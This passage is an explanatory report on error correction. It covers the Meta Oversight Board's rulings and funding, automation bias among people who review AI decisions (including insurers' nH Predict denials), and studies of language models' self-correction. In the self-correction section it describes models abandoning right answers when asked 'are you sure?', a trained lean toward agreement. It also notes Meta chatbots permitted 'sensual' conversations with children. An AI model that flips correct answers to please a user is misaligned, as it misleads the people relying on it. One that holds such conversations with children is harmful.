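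Some recommendations have affected far more posts than any ruling could. Meta used to remove more content for the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", than for any other word. It treated the word as praise whenever a user applied it to someone on the company's list of dangerous people, even in a news report. The Board advised Meta to remove such posts only if they also contained signals of violence or broke another rule, such as the one against praising listed people. Meta adopted most of this advice. Among posts with over 50,000 views, the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts containing the word from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024.

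The new rule probably explains some of the rise, but the comparison has no control group. Israel's war with Hezbollah escalated shortly before the second period began, which gave people more reason to write about martyrs. The figure also combines legitimate posts that Meta would once have removed with glorification of violence that Meta now misses, so it can't show whether Meta's decisions became more accurate.

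Another recommendation gave Meta's reviewers more information. Users who appeal can now explain the context of their post, which the first reviewer may not have known, for example that it was satire or that it quoted hate speech to condemn it. In February 2024, users filed more than seven million appeals against removals under the hate speech rules, and 80% of those appeals included such an explanation. The Board doesn't report whether appeals with an explanation succeeded more often than those without, which would be the best test of the change.

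Meta measures most of these effects itself. Its *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact* explains that the assessments rely mainly on internal data, and that the Board independently assesses a selection using research tools Meta provides.

### Account bans and deepfakes in 2026

In 2026 the Board began a pilot in which it reviews account bans as well as decisions about posts. Meta referred the first case, in which it had permanently disabled a widely followed Instagram account for severe threats of violence against a journalist. On 4 June the Board upheld the ban but raised due process concerns about how Meta disables accounts in general.

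This ruling counts only as a success for Meta in an overturn rate. But a faulty process can reach the right answer when the violation is as plain as a threat of violence. Cases like that of Camille Hanson, who lost her accounts over alleged fraud, are harder. Because Meta itself chose to refer this ban, the ruling can't show how often users like her are in the right.

The Board's rulings on deepfakes, videos that use AI to imitate real people, have gone against Meta more often. In June 2026, the Board ordered Meta to take down a sexualised video impersonating a woman on Instagram. It found that such videos are "non-consensual by default" and that targets who are not public figures often have to report the videos themselves, according to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026).

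In September the Board called Meta's rules for deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritize AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). By late October it had overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two more videos. One showed a local politician in Britain voicing hatred of refugees. The other manipulated a young Muslim campaigner's likeness to make her appear to give health advice she had never given. It was part of a viral series of similar posts, so removing it alone would not have ended the bullying.

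Stricter enforcement against abusive fakes can also remove more satire. In 2024 the Board held that two AI-generated nude images of real public figures broke Meta's rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop". Later that year the Oversight Board (2024) faulted Meta for enforcing its bullying and harassment policy too broadly after the company removed an altered image of the US election candidates Kamala Harris and Tim Walz.

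### Too few cases, too slow, and paid for by Meta

In its first five years, the Board published just over 200 decisions. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calls this disappointingly few and notes that a ruling can take most of a year. The delay matters most for fast-moving events. During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a misleading AI video of damage in the Israeli city of Haifa appeared. The Board ruled in 2026 that Meta should have added a high-risk AI label, but by then most of the people the video might have misled had already seen it.

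Critics also doubt that the Board can be tough on the company that pays for it. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the Board since its early days, told Platformer that the funding arrangement "limits their willingness to push back". She gave the Board a C, though she would still have set it up. When Meta loosened its speech rules and cut back fact-checking in January 2025, the Board at first welcomed the changes to fact-checking. It stayed largely silent through later revelations, including that Meta's policies had let chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children.

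The Board points to its safeguards: members serve fixed terms, Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, and the company can't take back money because it dislikes a ruling. In April 2025 the Board sharply criticised Meta's January changes, as Reuters reported in *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Douek (2024), though critical of the Board in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits it with meaningful independence and real reforms to Meta's moderation. The Board admits to frustrations over its limited access and influence, but argues that no other outside body can question Meta so closely and that no other platform has accepted comparable oversight.

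The high overturn rate doesn't establish whether the Board is independent. Restoring or removing one post has little effect on Meta, so even a timid Board could reverse hundreds of these decisions. Recommendations and public criticism are a better test of independence, because they can affect Meta's costs and its relations with governments. The trust protects money that Meta has already paid, but the Board still needs the company to renew its funding every few years.

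That funding now looks less secure. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's money significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions. In late May, Carozza confirmed in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the Board had funding through 2028 and said that Meta would continue to refer difficult cases. He gave no amount and did not mention cuts. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, citing Reuters, puts the new payment at $13 million, compared with $30 million for Meta's previous top-up in 2024. The smaller payment is consistent with Platformer's account, but the two payments may cover different lengths of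 time, so they don't prove that the annual budget has shrunk.

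## Do people who review an AI's decision change it when it is wrong?

The Oversight Board can spend months on a single post, but most people who check an AI's work have a long queue and only minutes or seconds for each decision. They already have the AI's answer in front of them, and whether they change it when it is wrong depends partly on how much they trust the AI.

### Too much trust and too little

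Automation bias, or relying too heavily on a machine, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes too high a dose because software suggested it. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the software raised no alert. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws in software, takes this distinction from older research.

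The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to trust one's own judgement over a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

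Automation bias makes reviewers miss more of an AI's errors, and algorithm aversion makes them overturn more of its correct decisions. The same person can show both, for example by accepting wrong advice on hard cases and rejecting correct advice on cases that seem easy.

### Friend or enemy

Kahn and colleagues looked for both tendencies in 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

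In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of the trials in which it was wrong, and the public in about 18%. These figures leave out the AI errors that went uncorrected because people had already chosen the wrong answer before they saw its advice. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to chance. If their first answers in the experiment were equally good, the cadets caught roughly 69% of the AI's errors (77% minus the 8% who switched) and the public 34%. On the same assumption, cadets gave up a correct answer about one time in nine, and the public about one time in three.

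Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the public's switching may have been sensible. The gap between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, so skill alone is less likely to explain it. The cadets' training may have helped, but they also took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The results don't include a false-reversal rate. Kahn and colleagues count a failure to switch to right advice as algorithm aversion, and they find it in about 45% of all trials in both groups. That count probably includes many people who already had the right answer and kept it. The advice was right in only about half of the trials, so otherwise people would have had to reject right advice about nine times in ten. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first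 answer.

The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). That would be sensible at work if the label were true, but in the experiment, advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others.

### Effort and habit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of its wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Disagreeing takes extra effort on many review screens too, because the reviewer can accept the AI's decision with one click but has to write a justification to disagree.

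Wrong advice can mislead professionals too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, cites a meta-analysis of medical software for tasks such as reading heart traces and giving drugs, which found that wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If doctors would misjudge 20 of 100 cases unaided, they would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice on every case. They would still catch about 75 of the software's 100 errors, while someone who approved everything would catch none.

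Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and its reviewer catches half, leaving 50. A better program makes only 50 errors, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches ten, leaving 40. An organisation that judged the reviewer by the final error rate would see an improvement and miss that the reviewer now catches a fifth of the errors instead of half.

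### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 40 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them. An agency feels safe adopting a tool it might otherwise have rejected, and when the tool does harm, the agency and the seller can avoid responsibility because a person was supposed to be in control.

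Suppose a benefits office is considering software that would wrongly stop payments to 100 people a month. The office would normally reject software that made so many errors, but it buys this software after promising that a caseworker will check every decision. If the caseworkers catch 30 of the errors, 70 people still lose their benefits. The review helps the 30, but without the promise of a review, the office would not have bought the software and the other 70 would have kept their benefits.

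Green does not think stricter wording solves the problem. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an article he co-wrote, which warns against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote. He would rather hold the institution accountable for the algorithm. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have a say.

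Defenders of human review reply that much of the evidence comes from people with little reason to try. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies had experts do tasks from their own jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also had experts do tasks from their own jobs.

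On this view, a review can work if the reviewer has enough time, the authority to disagree, and information that makes the AI's answer easy to check. The AI's explanation does not always make checking easier. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on an AI more, and they help when checking its answer is easier than solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but some people in the West Point experiment, which did this, still gave up right answers.

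Green's own observations are partly compatible with the reply. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him telling the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. More staff could fix that. But organisations often buy this software to save staff time, and a review as thorough as a fresh decision would use up most of the saving. The review that the reply describes is possible, but Green doubts whether organisations will pay for it.

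### Denials in Medicare Advantage

The dispute has gone furthest in American health insurance. About 33 million people receive benefits from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. The insurer usually has to approve expensive care, such as a stay in a nursing facility, in advance. This is called prior authorisation, and some insurers use AI when they review the requests.

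The most recent figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. KFF also gives figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly and requires prior authorisation for only a few services.

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
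|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 7.7% | 27.6% |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Appeals that overturned the denial | 80.7% | 28.7% |
| Share of all denials overturned on appeal | 9.3% | 1.8% |

Some of the denials behind the 80.7% figure may have been reasonable when the insurer made them. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked required documents, in which case the appeal succeeded because it brought new evidence. Patients and doctors may also appeal mainly when their case is strong, as users of online platforms seem to.

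The low rate of appeals matters more for patients. Of every 1,000 denials, patients or their doctors appeal 115 and win 93, at least in part. Nobody contests the other 885. Assuming all 93 overturned denials were errors, appeals corrected most of the errors only if fewer than 93 of the uncontested denials (about one in ten) were also wrong. If a quarter were wrong, about 221 errors would remain, and appeals would have corrected only about 30% of the total.

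The trend in appeals suggests that many of the denials patients don't appeal could be overturned. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that patients appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, but the overturn rate stayed above 80% every year. If patients had already been appealing the strongest cases, the extra appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have fallen. The mix of denials may have changed over that time, so this is not proof.

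Insurers also differ widely. Centene overturned 95.5% of the denials that patients appealed, while Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, overturned 51%. Patients appealed 19.9% of CVS Health's denials and 1.6% of Kaiser's. UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate, 12.8%.

### Who decided to stop paying?

KFF's figures don't separate denials that involved software from the rest. The best-known dispute about such denials concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, describes the program and the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). The program compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care they should need. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealth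 stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of care, until he died, and his estate is now suing on behalf of patients in the same position.

The complaint alleges that patients who appealed such denials won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts have called this a "90% error rate". At the alleged rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate among the other 9,980 denials is unknown and could be anywhere from near 0% to near 100%.

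UnitedHealth Group denies that the program makes the decisions. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, one of about 122 doctors reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. In principle, this is a good way to prevent wrongful denials, because a denial needs a second review by someone better qualified.

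The design fails if staff are not free to disagree with the program. Potter cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. A coordinator under that pressure has reason to send a patient's case to a doctor once the predicted days run out. The doctor could still approve more care, so the outcome depends heavily on what the doctor sees and how long they spend on the case.

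The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In a March order, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), the judge left that question for later in the case. He told the company to hand over documents on whether it designed the program to supplant doctors' decisions, and on how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. The order also cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That rise doesn't establish that the new denials were wrong, since the company may previously have paid for care that patients did not need. The case had not reached trial by August, when the plaintiffs filed *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*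 (2026) to stop UnitedHealth from adding a late defence.

A separate lawsuit accuses another insurer, Cigna, of more obvious rubber-stamping. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors could not have read the medical files, so their signatures could not have depended on whether each denial was right. The denials might still have been correct if the software applied a simple rule reliably, but the doctors' review would not have made them so.

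### What the law asks of the reviewer

The case against UnitedHealth is based on a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. In Europe, the right to human intervention comes from Article 22 of the GDPR. The article restricts serious decisions that a machine makes alone, with exceptions such as when the person has consented.

As under the British rules, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signed one denial a second would fail these tests, and a coordinator who faced discipline for departing from a prediction might lack real authority. But a reviewer could pass all of these tests, which concern only position and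 conduct, and still catch few errors. Green therefore wants evidence that the oversight works.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight and names automation bias, does not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management, so companies still lack an agreed method for meeting the oversight duty.

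### When the human verdict is wrong

These laws mostly treat the person as a safeguard against the machine's mistakes, but a group of experts in theoretical physics recently found that they had made some of the mistakes themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 unpublished research problems, with answers, collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers gave the problems to several AI systems and compared the numerical results with the specialists' answers.

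The graders at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved. When they looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right every time. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The problem it missed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution involved a play on the problem's wording.

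A reviewer who replaced Astra's answer with the original one whenever the two differed would have corrected one error and introduced several. At 98% accuracy, the break-even ratio is 49 right answers to each wrong one, so even a reviewer who corrects every error lowers accuracy by spoiling more than one right answer in 49. Always accepting Astra's answers would not have been safe either. Without web access, it solved 46 problems and wrongly called two of the others impossible.

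The second look worked because the specialists treated the disagreement as a reason to check their own calculations as well as Astra's. It depended on a disagreement, so if a specialist and Astra had made the same mistake, the researchers would have marked both answers correct. Matching errors were unlikely to arise by chance because the answers are hard to guess. But some specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, and those tools could have led them to the same mistake as Astra.

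## Can a model correct its own answer by looking again?

The physics specialists rechecked their solutions because GPT-6 Astra had reached different answers. A language model reviewing its own work usually has only the question, the text it has just written and an instruction to look for mistakes, with no different answer to compare. Researchers call self-correction without any other input "intrinsic", and they have disagreed since 2023 about whether it works.

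### The self-critique loop

In a typical loop, the model answers a question, criticises its answer and then writes a new answer based on the criticism. It can repeat the criticism and rewriting until a critique lists no faults or it reaches the operator's limit on rounds.

Suppose a customer pays for three €4.50 sandwiches with a €20 note, and the model calculates the total as €12.50 and the change as €7.50. A good critique would correct the total to €13.50, and the revision would give the change as €6.50. But the same model writes the answer, the critique and the revision, so whatever led it to write €12.50 may also lead it to approve that total. If the first answer was right, a critique that finds an imaginary fault can lead the model to replace it with a wrong one.

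Revising an answer can help even without a critique. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had small models write eight solutions to each maths problem, critique and revise each one over four rounds, and then vote. On 500 competition problems, their smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 58% right, compared with 29% when it voted on eight unrevised solutions. It still got 56% right when the researchers left out the critique and had it revise its working directly. Most of the gain therefore came from revision, which also took far more computing than the plain vote. Some revisions spoiled right solutions and others fixed wrong ones, but the vote helped to outweigh the spoiled ones.

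### The early dispute

In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, the best-known loop of this kind. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Output Critique* that it improved results by an average of 20% across a range of tasks, but only modestly in mathematical reasoning, even with outside help.

Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues replied with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. It contains the GPT-4 result mentioned earlier, in which self-review cut the model's right answers from 191 to 183 out of 200. It also explains why similar loops had seemed to help. Some researchers had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's right answers rose from 191 to 195. Reitich points out that the model must have fixed four wrong answers and spoiled no right ones,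 because it never had a chance to revise a right answer.

Using an answer key to send back only wrong answers forces the false-reversal rate to zero, because the model never reconsiders a correct answer. It also gives the model a hint, since being asked to try again means its first answer was wrong. On yes-or-no questions, a model could score 100% just by switching its answer whenever that happened. Outside an experiment, anyone who had the key wouldn't need the model's answer.

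In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction and found that unrealistic set-ups and unfair comparisons had inflated many of the claims. They asked, among other things, whether a review improves on the best first answer the model could have given. If the first prompt is careless and the second adds helpful instructions, the review gets credit for instructions that could have been in the first prompt. They concluded that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback is available, and that fine-tuning (further training on examples) can also make it work if there is plenty of training data. They found no prior work in which prompting alone had succeeded, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

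### More favourable results

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion with a benchmark called CorrectBench. The benchmark has about 100 questions from each of seven existing tests, and the results are averages over several models, mostly from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86% to 92% on school maths, from 75% to 82% on competition maths, and from 19% to 41% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

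The GPQA gain may be less impressive than it looks. The questions normally come with four options, so guessing would score 25%. A first score of 19% suggests that something other than a lack of knowledge lowered the models' score, perhaps answers in a format the grader couldn't read. On school maths, a prompt to reason step by step also brought accuracy to 92%, without any review.

Some self-review loops lowered accuracy. Reflexion, a method designed to use outside feedback, reduced it from 86% to 68% on school maths when researchers ran it without that feedback.

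Tie and colleagues' main results are overall accuracies, which don't separate errors fixed from errors introduced. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, counted both for five models. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check, because the model can put them into the formula. They also used BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. The table converts some of their counts into catch rates and false-reversal rates.

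| Model and task | Accuracy before review | Catch rate | False-reversal rate | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logical formulas | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |

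For Haiku on the BBEH puzzles, the accuracy formula gives

0.350 × (1 − 0.379) + 0.650 × 0.196 = 0.345

so the review cost it half a percentage point. On the formulas, the same model fixed three-quarters of its errors and spoiled nothing. The ease of checking is the likeliest reason for the difference. Stav and colleagues also had two other language models rate how easy the answers to each type of BBEH puzzle were to check, and self-review tended to help more on the easier ones.

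The last row shows how a poor reviewer can still raise accuracy. DeepSeek changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so few right answers that it fixed more errors than it introduced. If it had started at 80% accuracy, the same rates of fixing and introducing errors would have cut its accuracy to 33%. Many of the right answers it lost may have been lucky guesses.

Some of the gains may come from extra time on the problem rather than from spotting errors. Stav and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't compare the review with a fresh attempt or with a vote among several answers.

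### Why "are you sure?" can flip a right answer

A user who asks "are you sure?" after every answer gives the model no information about which answers are wrong. But models learn from human writing, in which people often ask this when they suspect a mistake. Developers then train them on people's judgements of their replies, and this training tends to favour agreement. A model may therefore treat the question as evidence of an error and look for something to change.

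If a model changes its right and wrong answers at the same rate when it looks again, its review does not distinguish between them. If most of the answers were right to begin with, the review will spoil more than it fixes.

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined failures of self-correction in models including ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek. They found wavering answers, bias introduced by the prompt and patterns resembling human cognitive biases. An instruction to review can also make answers worse. Stav and colleagues had models play Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. When told to reconsider its clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced it about 99% of the time, and its average score fell by a tenth. The other four models improved, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the drop.

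A different prompt can prevent much of the damage from self-correction. In Liu and Meng's tests, self-correction lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. When they prompted it to verify its answer first, the rate at which it changed correct answers to wrong ones fell from 2% to zero, and self-correction raised its accuracy by 0.2 points. Liu and Meng suspect that catching more errors requires training.

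If a model changes even a small share of its right answers to wrong ones in each round of review, its accuracy can fall over several rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports this kind of decline in its experiments, where models often failed to recognise that their answers were right and changed them to wrong ones over repeated rounds.

### Does it matter who made the mistake?

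A model may miss an error in its own text because it lacks the knowledge to spot it, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. To tell these apart, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places a wrong statement, such as "the answer is 3" in reply to "what is 1 + 1?", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and has the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the mistake when it was in the user's message but not when it was in its own reply.

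Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's but 28% when the error is its own has a blind spot of about 65%, the share of corrections it is capable of making but fails to make. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, none of which was a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). It was smaller but still large in two commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

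These figures come from planted errors, many very easy to spot. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors to the models as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Presenting a model's answer as someone else's would therefore help with perhaps one in ten of the errors it makes itself, and the model may not know enough to catch many of the others.

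The blind spot probably comes from training. Developers teach models to converse using examples of good replies, which rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. In five widely used collections, the typical reply contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", compared with 30 in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%. Because every test item contained an error, these results don't show how many right answers adding "Wait" would turn wrong.

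Moving the review to a new conversation is a simple way to hide who wrote the text. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them in four ways.

| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | 28% | 26% |
| Same session, second review | 23% | 21% |
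| New session, with the original request | 22% | 27% |
| New session, text only | 27% | 32% |

A review in a new session with only the text did better than a second review in the old session, but it had no clear advantage over a single review in the old session. All four methods missed more than 70% of the planted errors. A reported problem that matched no planted error counted as a false alarm even if it was a real flaw, so the last column may make the methods look worse than they are.

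In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that a review in a new session also beat a single review in the old one. Song withdrew that claim after finding that the text of one run's results appeared almost word for word in the script that had saved them, which left their origin in doubt. The remaining comparison also has a weakness, because the artifacts and the reviews in the old session were in Korean, while the reviews in the new sessions were in English.

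Song also used new sessions to check the paper itself. One found 15 errors, and another found ten problems with the references, including seven entries with invented or incorrect author names. But the published first version still credited Tsui with figures that don't appear in Tsui's paper. Song found that error by comparing every citation with its source.

### Stronger models and trained self-correction

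In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) found that a stronger model fixed a smaller share of its own mistakes than two weaker ones on 500 of the harder problems from a school maths test. DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right and fixed five of its 30 errors, or 17%. GPT-3.5 got 66% right and fixed 27% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and fixed 29%.

Thirty errors are too few to establish this. DeepSeek's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' results. All three models are also old.

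Li's explanation is still reasonable. Weaker models make more calculation slips, which a second attempt can easily correct, while a strong model's few errors tend to come from misunderstanding the problem. By the models' own classification, calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. Haiku fixed 29% of its errors but recognised only 10% of them as errors, which suggests that it often solved the problem again without identifying the mistake.

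Under the break-even rule, a strong model has even less room for error when it reviews its own answers. At DeepSeek's accuracy and catch rate, a review would lower accuracy if it changed more than about 1% of right answers to wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the threshold is nearly 14%. Li tested only wrong answers, so these models' actual false-reversal rates are unknown. Liu and Meng measured false-reversal rates and found that self-correction lowered accuracy in every model whose rate was above about 0.5%.

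Newer models also have trouble recognising a right answer. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, models wrote eight solutions to each of 86 competition problems and then chose one. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one right solution for 54.7% of the problems but chose a right one for only 41.9%.

Small models struggle to correct their mistakes even after seeing the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed models their wrong solutions alongside the correct answers and had them write themselves hints that didn't give the answer away. The models then tried again with only the hints. Overall accuracy rose by just 4.4 points on average, even though it couldn't fall, because the models retried only the problems they had got wrong. Some of that gain could have come from having a second attempt. Longer hints tended to help less, and many contained repetition or invented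 additions to the problem. The largest model had about eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the result may not apply to much larger models.

Training can address both kinds of mistake. SCoRe, a method that Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The training covers several turns, so the model learns to revise answers as well as produce them. Because the reward depends on the final answer, the model loses reward both when it leaves an error in place and when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. In principle, training can therefore improve the catch rate and the false-reversal rate together, whereas changes to the prompt tend to improve one at the expense of the other.

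Reasoning models do much of this checking before they answer. They write out their reasoning at length, often writing "wait" and trying another approach. The model may already have reviewed its answer several times before the user sees it, so the remaining errors are ones its own checks missed. This would explain why a further review often adds little. In CorrectBench, the average gain was close to zero for DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, although another reasoning model, QwQ, improved on most tests. Gemini 3 Pro's small gain on the BBEH puzzles fits the same pattern.

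An extra review can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Wan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on the Game of 24, a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24. R1 solved 85% of the puzzles at first and 52% after one round of Self-Refine. If the set contained 98 puzzles, as the published percentages suggest, the review fixed five of 15 wrong answers and spoiled 37 of 83 right ones. On 30 competition maths problems from 2025, the same kind of review fixed six answers and spoiled four.

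Wan and colleagues chose tasks because self-correction tends to fail on them, so R1's loss isn't typical. Some of the loss may not reflect bad reasoning. With another method, which reviews answers against a checklist, o3-mini fell from 87% to exactly zero on the same game, which looks more like a fault in the format of its answers than 85 separate mistakes.

One proposed method has the model describe the problem and its constraints before revising its answer. With this method, R1 ended slightly more accurate than it started on the Game of 24, and GPT-4o went from 86% to 100% on a word-sorting task without changing any correct answer to a wrong one. The description gives the model something to check its answer against, much as a logical formula does.

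Few experiments on intrinsic self-correction have used models close to the frontier. The strongest models Liu and Meng tested were Claude Opus 4.6, which gained 0.6 points, and GPT-5, which lost accuracy. Stav and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro for some tasks and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro for others, and Song used only Claude Opus 4.6. Li, Bilal and colleagues, and Igitkhanian and Arakelyan used only small or old models, as did Tsui in most experiments. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so it is still unclear how well the newest models review their own answers.

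### Test runs, proof checkers and exact feedback

An external signal gives the reviewer evidence that it could not get by rereading. If a model writes a program to sort names and a test finds them in the wrong order, the result shows that the program is wrong and often roughly where the error is. Revision can also stop as soon as the program passes every test, so the model doesn't break a version that passes. Huang and colleagues' answer key also stopped revision once an answer was correct, but a test can be written before anyone has a correct program.

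Tests can also help an operator find and undo bad revisions. In Reitich's experiment, Llama 3.2 broke some of its working programs, and rerunning the tests showed which ones, so an operator could have restored the originals.

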